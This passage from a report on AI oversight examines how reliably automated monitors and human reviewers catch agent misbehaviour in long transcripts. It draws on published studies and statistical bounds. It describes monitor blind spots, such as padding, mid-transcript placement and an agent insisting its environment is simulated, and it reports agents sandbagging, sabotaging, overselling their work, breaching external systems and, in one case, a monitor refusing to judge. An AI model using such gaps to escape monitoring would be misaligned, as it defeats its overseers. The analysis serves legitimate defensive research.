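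Alongside the near-complete detection, OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A monitor with 98% detection and a 5% false alarm rate would produce that ratio at a prevalence of about 3.3%. At the 0.1% prevalence in the last row of the earlier table, the same monitor would produce about 100,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches.

Hall and Thompson conclude that current monitors don't seem feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The arithmetic supports this. Someone who knows the monitor's error rates can correct the total number of flags without finding out which ones are real:

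prevalence = (share of runs flagged − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

In the worked example, the monitor flagged 6.64% of sessions. Subtracting the 5% false-positive rate and dividing by 0.91 − 0.05, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, recovers the prevalence of 1.9% without anyone reading the flagged sessions. The errors that make individual flags unreliable don't prevent this estimate as long as their average rate is known.

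When problems are rare, a small error in the false alarm rate can badly distort the corrected estimate. If the false alarm rate were really 6%, the same flags would imply a prevalence of 0.75%. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, mistaking a false alarm rate of 5% for 4.9% would double the estimate. A developer can therefore use a monitor to learn whether agents oversell their work in a third of sessions or a twentieth, but can't reliably use it to distinguish one session in a thousand from none. An estimate for a whole collection also doesn't establish that a particular run was clean.

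### The people who check the flags

The calculations above assume that a person who opens a flagged run judges it correctly, which becomes less likely after many false alarms. Voss writes in a blog post that between 85% and 99% of alarms from hospital patient monitors are false or need no action, and that nurses stop responding to them. The comparison is loose, since a ward alarm interrupts other work and a flagged transcript can wait. But with severe evasion at 1.9%, false alarms would make up 74% of the flags, rising to 87% with 100-segment runs.

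People also miss rare things when they are paying attention. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Wolfe and colleagues found the effect again in 2007 with simulated luggage searches. People had become more reluctant to report a target, much like a reviewer whose threshold has risen, but no worse at telling targets from other objects. Several attempts to change this failed, but short practice periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in the same year that many misses were slips of the hand by people used to answering "no", because most disappeared when volunteers could correct their last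 answer.

Experts also miss more when problems are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) added known cancer cases to the normal workload of a breast screening clinic, much as a developer might use seeded problems. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic, but 12% when they saw the same cases in a test where about half of the images showed cancer.

For someone checking flags, the relevant prevalence is the share of flags that are real. At 26%, about one flag in four is a real problem, which is far from the conditions in which the volunteers missed most. The 2% rate for severe overselling at Transluce is much closer to those conditions. A monitor with few false alarms therefore saves time and may also help the people checking its flags to judge them better.

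The size of the effect may well be different for transcripts. The volunteers and radiologists were searching images, while a person reviewing a flagged passage usually has the monitor's stated reason and time to check it. This removes most of the searching and the slips that come from answering quickly. But reviewers are still tempted to dismiss the next flag after forty harmless ones, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. A developer can measure this by mixing seeded problems into the flags and counting how many the staff dismiss. If they wrongly dismiss 30%, the review as a whole detects only 64% of problem runs, even though the monitor flags 91%.

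## What experiments show about AI monitors on long transcripts

Several studies found that monitors miss more in longer transcripts, even when they receive the whole text. The calculations so far assume that a monitor reads every segment equally well however long the run is, so they are probably too optimistic about long runs.

There are three likely explanations, and each suggests a different remedy. The monitor may give some of the text too little attention, much as in the random-search formula, and need to read more. Its threshold for flagging may effectively be higher on longer runs, as in the threshold calculation, in which case the developer has to accept more false alarms or find a monitor that better distinguishes problems from harmless work. Or the monitor may read less accurately when its input is long. If so, giving it the same text in smaller pieces should help.

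Research outside monitoring provides evidence for the third explanation. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), in *Context Rot*, tested 18 models on deliberately simple tasks, such as copying out a series of repeated words, and found that performance fell as the input grew.

AI monitors sometimes fail to score part of a transcript. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), three large models scored the individual steps of their own runs for signs of sabotage. In one set of tests, 228 steps from one model's longest honest runs went unscored because the monitor's input no longer fit in the *context window*, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. In another set, two of the models each left more than 1,200 steps unscored because they ran out of room or gave no verdict. The paper excludes these steps from its accuracy figures. A reviewer who counted them as clean would be claiming that sabotage was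 absent from steps the monitor never judged.

### Adding harmless work to a transcript

The test with the longest transcripts comes from *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026). Martin and Roger point out that coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. They made long transcripts in two ways from real, harmless sessions with the coding agent Claude Code.

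In the first, they added a dangerous command to one of the agent's tool calls. The command either sent the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a script. In the second, they took transcripts from MonitorBench, a collection of test cases, in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall, and added harmless sessions before them, or both before and after. The firewall cases are subtler than the inserted commands, which are obvious to anyone who looks at them.

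The monitors were Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each received the whole transcript with instructions similar to those Anthropic uses for its automated reviews, and had to answer true or false. Martin and Roger adjusted the instructions for each model until it wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. They did not measure this rate precisely, so their comparisons of one model at different transcript lengths are more reliable than those between models.

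When 800,000 tokens of harmless work came first, the monitors missed the firewall cases 2 to 30 times as often as in the original, shorter transcripts. A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so the monitor with the thirtyfold increase must have originally missed no more than about 3% of these cases. The inserted commands also became much harder to catch, and no monitor found all of them in the long transcripts.

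Each monitor received the whole transcript, so unread text doesn't explain these results, but a rising threshold might. Suppose a run grows from one segment of 10,000 tokens to 81 such segments, and the developer keeps false alarms at 2% of runs. The threshold calculation then gives 4 times as many misses if problem segments score 3 standard deviations above clean ones, and 40 times as many if they score 5 above. Increases as large as the ones Martin and Roger found could therefore occur even if the monitor remained just as good at telling problem segments from clean ones. Their monitors gave only true-or-false answers, so there are no scores to show whether this happened.

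### Where the problem is in the transcript

Changing the problem's position distinguishes the explanations better, because a threshold applies equally to every segment. When Martin and Roger moved the inserted command through the transcript, the monitors had the most trouble detecting it in the middle. Martin and Roger then padded the firewall transcripts on both sides. With 500,000 tokens before the problem and 100,000 after it, detection fell to 5% for a model without extended reasoning. Detection also fell for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, but by much less.

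The text *after* the problem has a surprisingly large effect on detection. The models could identify an inserted command if the transcript stopped immediately after it, even with all the earlier harmless work included. A rising threshold doesn't explain this, because in the threshold calculation, adding 100,000 tokens to a run of about 500,000 lowers detection only from 36% to 34%, for a monitor with a gap of 3 standard deviations and false alarms on 2% of runs.

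So at least part of the loss comes from the reading itself. The position results don't show exactly what goes wrong. The monitor might give little attention to the middle of the transcript, or it might process the command properly but fail to use that information when answering several hundred thousand tokens later.

### Losses at much shorter lengths

Monitors can run into trouble long before 800,000 tokens. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, used runs from SHADE-Arena, a collection of sabotage tests. In these runs, an agent reads a user's emails, works out how much money she owes her friends and pays them. Yang and colleagues added harmless email and file searches to create six length groups, from under 10,000 tokens to more than 50,000. They tested four kinds of problem:

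- The agent pays an email address that differs by one letter from the one the user gave.
- The user names a role, such as the logistics lead, and the agent pays someone else.
- The agent makes several small payments in place of one large payment that is forbidden.
- The agent spends money from a budget category that the user had ruled out.

The problem appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the run, with 20 runs for each combination of length and position. Every run had a harmless twin that was identical except for the problem. Seven Claude models scored each run's suspiciousness from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues defined the *suspicion gap* as the average score of the problem runs minus the average score of the harmless runs.

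For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was close to zero in the longest group. The loss was greatest for the misspelled address and the divided payment. The other two kinds of problem had a small gap at every length, so length was not the main difficulty there. The monitor's instructions, under which actions without explicit authorisation were not suspicious, may have contributed.

A gap between average scores doesn't depend on any threshold, but it could still narrow because a longer run contains more harmless segments. If a run's score is that of its most suspicious segment, going from one segment to five narrows an average gap of 3 standard deviations to about 1.9, which is still far from zero. This effect also can't make harmless runs score higher on average than their harmful twins, as happened in some tests beyond 30,000 tokens. These monitors probably read longer transcripts less accurately.

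The added searches might be partly responsible, since they made the runs look less like ordinary ones. For three of the four kinds of problem, they made up more than half of the text in the longest group. For the fourth, the divided payment, they made up only 6%, but the gap collapsed there too.

Some monitors did not always give a score. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every request to judge a divided-payment run below 40,000 tokens, apparently because it thought it was being asked to help with money laundering. It refused between 80% and 87% of the requests to judge longer runs. Developers have to count these refusals separately because they are neither flags nor clean results.

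#### When the first flag comes

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) tested monitors on even shorter runs of 3 to 20 steps, which other language models had written based on real security incidents. GPT-4.1-mini judged each run one step at a time. A flag counted as timely if it was the monitor's first in that run and came at the step where the problem began or within the next three. The percentages below are out of the problem runs in which the monitor flagged at least one step.

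| What varied | Setting | Timely first flag |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 3–8 steps | 71% |
| | 9–14 steps | 59% |
| | 15–20 steps | 47% |
| Where the problem began | First quarter | 68% |
| | Middle half | 59% |
| | Last quarter | 49% |
| Earlier steps shown to the monitor | None | 52% |
| | 3 | 56% |
| | 5 | 59% |
| | All | 55% |

The figures for length and position are weak evidence that the monitor read worse. It wrongly flagged 36.4% of the clean runs in these tests, and a false alarm before the problem means that the first flag can no longer be timely. A constant false alarm rate of about 3.5% per step would produce that 36.4%. It would also put a false alarm ahead of the problem in about 8% of the short runs and 25% of the long ones. Accumulating false alarms could therefore account for a good part of the decline. They would also explain why problems late in the run did worst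 here, whereas Martin and Roger's monitors had most difficulty in the middle. (On a separate set of 216 runs, based on incidents that the developers of the tests had set aside, the false alarm rate was only 5.6%.)

The last part of the table is a cleaner comparison because the monitor judged the same steps each time and only the amount of earlier text varied. Some history helped, presumably because a step is easier to judge when the monitor knows what led to it. Showing the whole history was slightly worse than showing five steps, but each percentage is based on fewer than 400 flagged runs, so a difference of four points could be chance.

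#### Averages that describe no monitor

Averaging over several monitors can make all of them appear to get gradually worse. Xu tested this with the customer-data leaks described earlier, in sessions of 2 to 64 turns. The monitors received a second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two runs, so longer sessions added text but still required comparing only one stated value.

Only two of the seven monitors got worse as transcripts grew longer, although the average over all seven declined smoothly. Between 2 and 64 turns, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 percentage points of balanced accuracy, falling from nearly perfect to barely better than chance. The other five stayed about level or improved by up to 9 points. Results on short sessions did not predict which monitors would fail.

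This is fairly direct evidence that some models read less accurately as transcripts get longer, because the number of comparisons that could go wrong did not increase. It is also evidence that others don't, at least up to 64 turns. These are older models, and a real coding session can be far longer. Still, a developer who knows only how monitors behave on average could easily choose one of the two that fail, so it is safer to test the particular monitor on transcripts as long as those it will read.

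When Xu's monitors had only one run to read, they scored about 50% at every transcript length. These steady scores don't show that the monitors are robust to length, because they were no better than chance even on the shortest transcripts.

### Reading in smaller pieces

If a monitor reads long inputs less accurately, splitting them up should raise detection. A small experiment tested this on 553 of METR's MALT transcripts, 293 of them harmless and 260 from METR's sandbagging category. GPT-4.1 mini scored each transcript, of up to 150,000 tokens, first as a whole and then in chunks of 20 messages. In the chunked condition, the transcript's score was the highest score of any chunk. The threshold for a flag was 50 out of 100 in both conditions.

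The chunked monitor found many problems that the whole-transcript monitor had missed:

| What the agent did | Share of the earlier misses that chunking caught |
|---|---|
| Deliberately left the task partly unsolved | about 93% |
| Pretended to be a weaker model | about 86% |
| Refused to do the task | about 45% |

For sabotage the gain was marginal. Only one transcript went the other way, flagged as a whole but missed in chunks.

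Reading in chunks gives a monitor more opportunities for false alarms, but the chunked monitor flagged none of the harmless transcripts. A difference in flagging threshold is therefore a poor explanation for the result. Unread text is also a poor explanation, since both monitors received the full transcripts. The result suggests that the model judged a stretch of behaviour less well when it had to judge a lot of other text at the same time.

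According to OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4.1 mini can retrieve a planted fact from anywhere in a million tokens without error. Finding a specified fact is evidently easier than recognising that an agent is underperforming on purpose, so a developer shouldn't choose a monitor for long transcripts based on a retrieval score.

The monitor missed some transcripts whether it read them whole or in chunks. It gave a score of about 0 to all 53 in which the agent was told to reason about unnecessary aspects of the task, and to all 17 in which the agent gave up although it could have continued. These misses look like the blind spots discussed earlier, which shorter inputs won't remove. The experiment was also small, with roughly 50 transcripts in most categories, one chunk size and one cutoff. Most of the agents were following instructions to underperform, so the figures may not apply to unprompted sandbagging.

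#### When longer transcripts are easier

Both methods detected refusals poorly in short transcripts and better in long ones, possibly because an agent that keeps refusing leaves more evidence in a longer run. The other categories did not show this pattern. The chunked monitor caught agents that left work unsolved or imitated a weaker model about equally well at all lengths.

This is a useful check on the studies by Martin and Roger and by Yang and colleagues, which added harmless text around a fixed amount of evidence. Their method isolates the effect of length in runs with a single problem, but it is a poor guide to runs where problems keep occurring at a constant rate.

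#### Checking the run as it grows

The drawback of chunks is that the monitor never processes evidence from two of them together. To keep the earlier context, Martin and Roger ran the monitor at several points in the transcript, each time on everything up to that point. They found that more frequent checks can improve detection. With frequent checks, a harmful action is always near the end of some input, where the monitors were better at detecting it.

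In the running example, a monitor that rereads the transcript from the start after every segment reads 10,000 tokens, then 20,000, and so on up to a million, for a total of 50.5 million. At $5 per million tokens, that costs about $250, compared with $5 for a single reading. Checking after every tenth segment costs $27.50. Discounts for text the model has already processed would narrow the difference. Each check also adds another chance of a false alarm.

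Felicia and colleagues showed the monitor only the current step and the five before it. The monitor has much less to read than if it reread everything, and it keeps some context, but it can't connect an action with something that happened fifty steps earlier.

### More reasoning, reminders and training

A developer can also leave the transcript whole and change how the monitor processes it. In Martin and Roger's tests, more reasoning usually raised detection, which fits the idea that these monitors put too little effort into long transcripts. But GPT-5.4 gained nothing from more reasoning when harmless work came before the firewall cases. Opus 4.6 did not use the larger reasoning budget it was given, so a developer can't count on a larger budget to fix the problem.

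Martin and Roger also placed a reminder to look for harmful actions after every tool call. Separately, they trained GPT-4.1 on monitoring tasks with 65,000-token inputs. One set of training examples contained artificial one-line attacks in real transcripts. Another contained computer-generated business records, such as a log of spending approvals and a policy stating who needed approval for what.

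| Change | Inserted commands | Firewall cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder after every tool call | Detection improved | No improvement with 300,000 tokens on each side |
| Training on artificial attacks | Large improvement | No statistically significant improvement |
| Training on business records | Small improvement | Detection got worse |

All three changes helped with the obvious commands but not with the subtler cases. It seems more likely that the reminders drew attention to commands the model could already recognise than that the monitor became more willing to flag anything, which would probably have helped with both. Martin and Roger suspect that training on artificial attacks mostly made the model more aware of commands that look out of place.

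The paper concludes that neither set of training examples is good enough for a monitor in real use. It takes the large improvement on inserted commands as a sign that models can do better on long inputs than they do with ordinary instructions, and suggests that better training could recover more of that ability. A developer who tested these changes only on obvious commands would think the problem was largely solved.

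### Extracting the facts before judging them

Yang and colleagues divided the work into two stages. First, a model reads the entire run and writes a *ledger*, a short structured list of the relevant facts in neutral language. For the misspelled address, the relevant facts are the address the user authorised and the one the agent paid. Another model then reads only the ledger, compares it with the rules and gives a suspicion score.

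With the ledger, Sonnet 4.5's suspicion gap in runs of more than 50,000 tokens rose from nearly zero to above 1.5, on a scale from 1 to 5, for most kinds of problem. All seven models got better at spotting payments from a budget category that the user had ruled out, but the weakest, Haiku 3.5, improved little on the more complex problems. For the divided payment, the neutral wording prevented refusals but sometimes caused the second model to miss that the list of payments was suspicious.

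The first stage still has to read the whole run, so if 50,000 tokens had stopped the models from finding the relevant facts, the ledger would have been as bad as the original judgement. For most of these problems, the models therefore seem to have been able to find the facts in a long run but not to judge the run correctly in the same pass. GPT-4.1 mini's perfect retrieval scores and poor judgement of whole transcripts fit this pattern.

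However, the comparison favours the ledger because Yang and colleagues' extraction instructions told the first model what to look for in each kind of problem, while the ordinary one-stage monitor received only a general request to find concerning behaviour. Such guidance can make a large difference on its own. Xu added one sentence asking monitors to check whether the value an assistant stated was the right kind for the field, for example an address and not a blood type. In cases where the leaked value was of the wrong kind, average balanced accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, without any ledger and in very short sessions. A fairer test would give the one-stage monitor the same hints as the first model.

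Models that carry out a task themselves show similar results. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) had models keep track of a changing situation over 100 turns. Their accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns when they kept the full history, but held up when they used a verified summary of the current state. Verification matters for an absence claim because the second stage can't discover a payment that the first stage left out of the ledger.

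### Newer models and spread-out problems

No published study has repeated the 800,000-token test on models released since summer 2026. The closest measurement used a different task and much shorter transcripts. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 100 real coding sessions in which a user eventually objected to something the agent had decided. The monitor saw each session up to that objection and had to identify a decision the user should check and cite the evidence for it.

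Sun and colleagues compared how three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, performed as monitors on the shortest third of the sessions (typically about 9,500 tokens) and the longest third (typically about 86,000). On average, the monitors cited at least one of the correct passages in 66.7% of the short sessions and 42.2% of the long ones.

These sessions contain no artificial padding, which makes them more realistic but makes the cause of any drop in performance harder to identify. Longer sessions may involve more difficult decisions, and they give the monitor more passages to choose from. Each third also contains only about 33 sessions. In these data, newer models still do worse on longer real sessions, but we can't tell whether they read long sessions less well or face a harder choice.

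Sun and colleagues also tried software that groups the passages of a session before the monitor reads them, placing each request next to the agent's actions and response. Like the ledger, this gives the monitor a better-organised text, but the software follows fixed rules instead of relying on a model to select the facts. It raised the average for the longest sessions to 53.0%, but the monitors still failed to cite a correct passage in nearly half of the long sessions.

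AI companies could fill part of this gap with data from their own monitors. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* identifies only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about how they review their internal agents' transcripts afterwards. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attack transcripts, but not how many of the flagged transcripts pass later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI points out that this is little reassurance if employees notice only obvious cases. Neither figure shows how detection changes with transcript length.

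The largest untested case is a problem spread over a whole run. Each problem in Martin and Roger's transcripts occupies a short section, and they expect that harmful actions in several distant steps could be harder to detect. The divided payment in Yang and colleagues' tests comes closest, but those runs were only around 50,000 tokens long. Even at that length, the ordinary monitor's suspicion gap collapsed, and the ledger was less dependable than for the other problems. A developer who needs to rule out such problems in a million-token run has no measured detection probability for them, and the figures for single commands are probably too optimistic.

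## How much confidence a clean review justifies

Finding no problems in a run is some evidence that it has none. How much confidence this justifies depends on how likely the run was to contain a problem before anyone read it, and how likely the review was to find a problem if there was one.

The earlier plan, which put most of its 30 readings in the segments where the agent ran tests, had a 67% chance of finding a problem in a run that contained one, if the planner was right about where problems tend to be. If 100 of 1,000 runs contain a problem, the plan finds 67 of them and misses 33. The 900 runs without a problem also end in a clean result, so 33 of the 933 clean results, or 3.5%, are wrong. If problems are instead equally likely in every segment, the same plan detects only 14% of them, and 86 of 986 clean results, or 8.7%, are wrong.

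With *r* for the prior chance of a problem and P for the detection probability, the general formula is

chance that a problem remains = *r*(1 − P) / (1 − *r*P)

The numerator is the share of all runs that have a missed problem, and the denominator is the share that end in a clean result. The formula assumes that somebody checks and clears every false alarm. Vets use the same calculation. AusVet's *Important formulae for surveillance* gives one minus this result, (1 − *r*)/(1 − *r*P), as the confidence that a herd is free of infection.

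| Prior chance of a problem | After a clean review with P = 14% | P = 67% | P = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.86% | 0.33% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.55% |
| 50% | 46% | 25% | 4.8% |

A developer who starts from the 1% prior can truthfully say, after the weakest of these reviews, that the run is more than 99% likely to be free of problems, but the likelihood was already 99% before the review. Anyone who publishes the final figure should therefore also publish P, so that readers can tell how much of the confidence came from reading the transcript.

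Lowering the probability of a problem from 10% to 1% requires a detection probability of 91%, and lowering it to 0.1% requires 99.1%. Under the random-search formula, this means reading 2.4 and 4.7 times the transcript's length, respectively. A second clean review also helps less than it seems if the monitor has a blind spot. The monitor described earlier notices 70% of problems in one reading but can never notice a fifth of them. One clean reading by this monitor lowers a 10% prior to 3.2%, and a second lowers it to 2.3%. Further readings cannot bring it below 2.2%.

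### Estimating detection with seeded problems

Nobody can read P off the review itself, so testers usually estimate it from the share of seeded problems that the review finds.

Suppose the monitor finds all twenty of twenty seeded problems. A monitor that detected only 86% of such problems would still find all twenty about 5% of the time, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. So the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is at least 86%. If the monitor misses one of the twenty, that bound drops to 78%. At the same confidence level, a bound of 95% requires 59 seeded problems without a miss, and a bound of 99% requires 299.

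Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes four such tests of the monitor that reads its employees' Claude Code sessions. The lower bounds in the last column follow from the published counts.

| Test transcripts | Number | Detected | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic runs with subtle attacks | 187 | 91% | 87% |
| Simple attacks from the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% | 92% |
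| Attacks from another outside group | 46 | 98% | 90% |
| Real sessions edited by hand to contain an attack | 5 | 100% | 55% |

The last test is probably the closest to what the monitor would face in practice, but it has only five cases, so it gives by far the weakest bound. The people who edited those sessions also did not try to get the attacks past a monitor by repeatedly adjusting them.

All these bounds apply only to problems like the seeded ones, and a monitor can still fail on something its testers had not thought of. In a later case, from 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. When Anthropic ran its newer reasoning-based monitors on the transcripts, they missed the incident that worried the company most. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude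 that no real harm was happening. Testing the monitor on seeded attacks in which no agent claims its actions are harmless would not reveal this weakness.

Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts that it believed might have had internet access, and reported three incidents. But the software search that selected those transcripts had missed others, including one that contained a fourth incident. The scan could not have detected that incident, however accurate it was, because it never covered that transcript.

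Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. Those four in effect served as seeded problems, and finding four out of four gives a lower bound of 47% on the share of such incidents the search would catch. Even that bound is generous, because the people who designed the wider search already knew what the four looked like.

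### A flag is only the first step

Seeding one monitor doesn't measure the whole review. A problem has to reach the monitor, the monitor has to flag it, any later filter has to let it through, and a person has to recognise it. Suppose (these figures are invented) that the monitor sees a quarter of the agent's activity and flags 91% of the problems it sees, that the filter keeps 80% of those, and that staff recognise 80% of what reaches them. The detection probability of the whole process is then

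0.25 × 0.91 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 15%

A clean result from this process lowers a prior of 10% to 8.7%. Someone who mistook the 91% for the detection probability would calculate 1.0% instead.

This is the main complaint in GovAI's study of how AI companies monitor their own agents. Anthropic publishes how often its monitor flags synthetic attacks, while OpenAI publishes a comparison with cases its employees had reported. GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot use either to work out how effective the monitoring is overall. In its first three recommendations, it asks for the missing factors in the multiplication: the share of model outputs that the companies monitor in each kind of use, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer, and the share of those that the reviewer escalates. It also asks for the delay between an attack and its detection, and for synthetic attacks that resemble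 the real ones a company fears.

Confidence in a clean review depends partly on the steps that follow the monitor. In February, Anthropic's monitor ran on at least 10% of code edits and commands for most employees and produced about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common false alarms, a third summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. If a real attack looked no worse than the other flags, the researcher would open its transcript about one time in 500. Catching it would therefore depend almost entirely on the filter and the summaries, neither of which Anthropic had tested.

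By August the company was publishing more about the first factor. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's second such report, lists how much of each kind of internal traffic the monitors read. One monitor read all the reasoning-mode output of common agent software. Another, which also saw the input, read 25% of the consequential tool calls from coding agents and 0.2% of most other agent traffic. According to the commentary, the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic it sampled at 0.2%. If a problem shows up in only one item of that traffic, even a perfect monitor has a 0.2% chance of seeing it, and a clean result lowers a 10% prior to 9.98%. (A long run gives the monitor more than one chance, since a later sample may include the earlier conversation.)

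Human reviewers also miss some of the problems flagged to them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags on faulty training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer. Although these reviewers were checking environments rather than transcripts of agents at work, their job was much the same. The post also says that Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents, which raises the first factor and leaves the others unchanged.

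### From one transcript to many

The best source for the prior is usually a review of similar runs. If a reviewer has read 299 transcripts without finding the problem, how common could it still be?

Doctors face this question when no patient in a series has had a side effect. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand gave the standard answer in 1983, and one of their examples was a series of 167 patients, none of whom had reacted badly to a treatment. If a share *p* of all patients would react, the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen patients reacts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. For 167 patients, the upper limit on *p* is 1.8%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this *rule of three*, for series of more than 30 cases, to surgeons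 who were claiming zero deaths for new keyhole operations based on a limited series.

For transcripts, the formula has to account for the problems the reviewer misses. If the reviewer detects a share *d* of problems, they will find one in a random transcript with probability *pd*, so the limit becomes about 3/(*nd*).

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Clean transcripts needed, error-free reviewer | Reviewer who detects 70% |
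|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 10 contain a problem | 29 | 42 |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 | 427 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,279 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 42,795 |

Claiming a rate ten times lower requires ten times as much reading. If each transcript is a million tokens and the monitor costs $5 per million, the reading in the second row costs about $1,500 for an error-free reviewer, and the reading in the last row about $150,000. A person would need 50 hours per transcript, so even the second row would take about 15,000 hours.

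No row in the table reaches zero, and adding more rows wouldn't change that. A sample of 299 transcripts would come out clean if no transcript contained a problem, but it would also come out clean 99.7% of the time if 1 in 100,000 did. Only reading the entire collection without error can establish for certain that it contains no problems, and the result applies only to that collection. In a set of 1,000 transcripts, an error-free reviewer can show with 95% confidence that fewer than ten contain a problem by reading 258. Showing with the same confidence that none does requires reading 950.

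SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI staff, and no real alert reached the highest level, which is meant for things like coherent scheming. For ten million runs, the rule limits the rate of such cases to 3 in ten million if the monitor never misses one, 6 in ten million if it catches half, and 300 in ten million if it catches one in a hundred. If it can't recognise scheming at all, the clean results set no limit. With a sample this large, nearly all the remaining doubt is about *d*.

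#### A limit is not an estimate

The 95% confidence level means that if at least 1% of transcripts contained a problem, a reviewer using this method would have at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that fewer than 1% did. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true share is below 1%. Calculating that probability would require a prior.

The upper limit depends on which "neutral" prior the analyst chooses. After 299 clean transcripts and an error-free reviewer, a prior that treats every prevalence as equally likely puts the 95% limit at about 1.0%. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1 and puts the limit at about 0.64%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues from such conflicts that analysts should use what they know. It also warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when used in later decisions.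 A developer with 30 clean runs has a limit of about 10%, but one who budgets as though a tenth of all runs contained a problem may spend heavily on the wrong thing. The limit shows what the sample has ruled out. A best estimate is better for the prior *r* in the update formula, but it has to come from similar runs by a similar agent, so a new model version can make the old sample nearly useless.

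### What animal-disease surveys do differently

Veterinary authorities routinely certify absence, because a country that can show its cattle are free of a disease may trade them with fewer restrictions. In *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) start from the same premise as the transcript argument above, that certainty would require testing every animal with a perfect test and that neither is possible. Investigators therefore assume that the disease is present at or above a chosen level, called the *design prevalence*, and estimate how likely the survey was to miss it.

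That level limits what a clean survey can claim. The *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring* of atypical scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats, states that with a design prevalence of 10% and no cases found, up to 10% of the population could still be infected. Meletis and colleagues repeat the advice that a survey should define a case, the population, the period and the design prevalence beforehand. An absence claim about agents could specify the same four things, but few do.

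*Assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2017*, a European review of surveys for a parasitic tapeworm, uses the same arithmetic as the table above. One survey, with a design prevalence of 1% and a test that detects 78% of infections, needed 383 samples from a population of 380,000 animals. The assessors repeated the calculation for a test that detects only 76% and got 393. The survey had 696 samples, which was enough in either case. A developer unsure whether a monitor detects 70% or 50% of problems could also calculate both sample sizes. In the second row of the table, the number of transcripts needed would rise from 427 to 598.

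#### Positive results that turn out to be false

People designing disease surveys once assumed perfect tests, infinite populations, or both. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, point out that these assumptions are almost never valid. Their method works with a finite population and a test that gives both false positives and false negatives. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* explains that the method lets an analyst claim that prevalence is below the level the survey was designed to detect even when some animals test positive, provided the number of positives stays under a cutoff.

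When false alarms are common, relying on a count of unchecked flags takes far more transcripts than checking each flag by hand. The monitor from the earlier calculation flags 91% of problem runs and 5% of clean ones. If 1% of runs contain a problem, it flags 5.86% of all runs, and if none does, it flags 5%. Telling those rates apart with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 7,500 transcripts and a cutoff of roughly 406 flags. If staff instead check every flag by hand and never make a mistake, 328 transcripts are enough, with about 16 flags to check.

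But the checks can discard real cases. The US agriculture department's animal health service, APHIS, warns that confirmatory tests remove false positives but also lower the sensitivity of the whole testing procedure, and that the sample size must be based on that lower figure. GovAI makes the same point about filters. If staff wrongly dismiss a fifth of the real flags, the required sample rises from 328 transcripts to 410.

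#### Choosing which animals to test

Meletis and colleagues also describe *risk-based* sampling, in which surveyors concentrate on animals that are more likely to be infected. Suppose a fifth of an agent's runs involve passwords, and problems are five times as common in those runs as in the rest. If 1% of all runs contain a problem, 2.8% of the password runs do, so 107 clean password runs support the same claim as 299 clean random ones. The smaller sample is enough only if the factor of five is right. If problems are just as common in the other runs, the 107 clean transcripts show only that fewer than 2.8% of all runs contain one.

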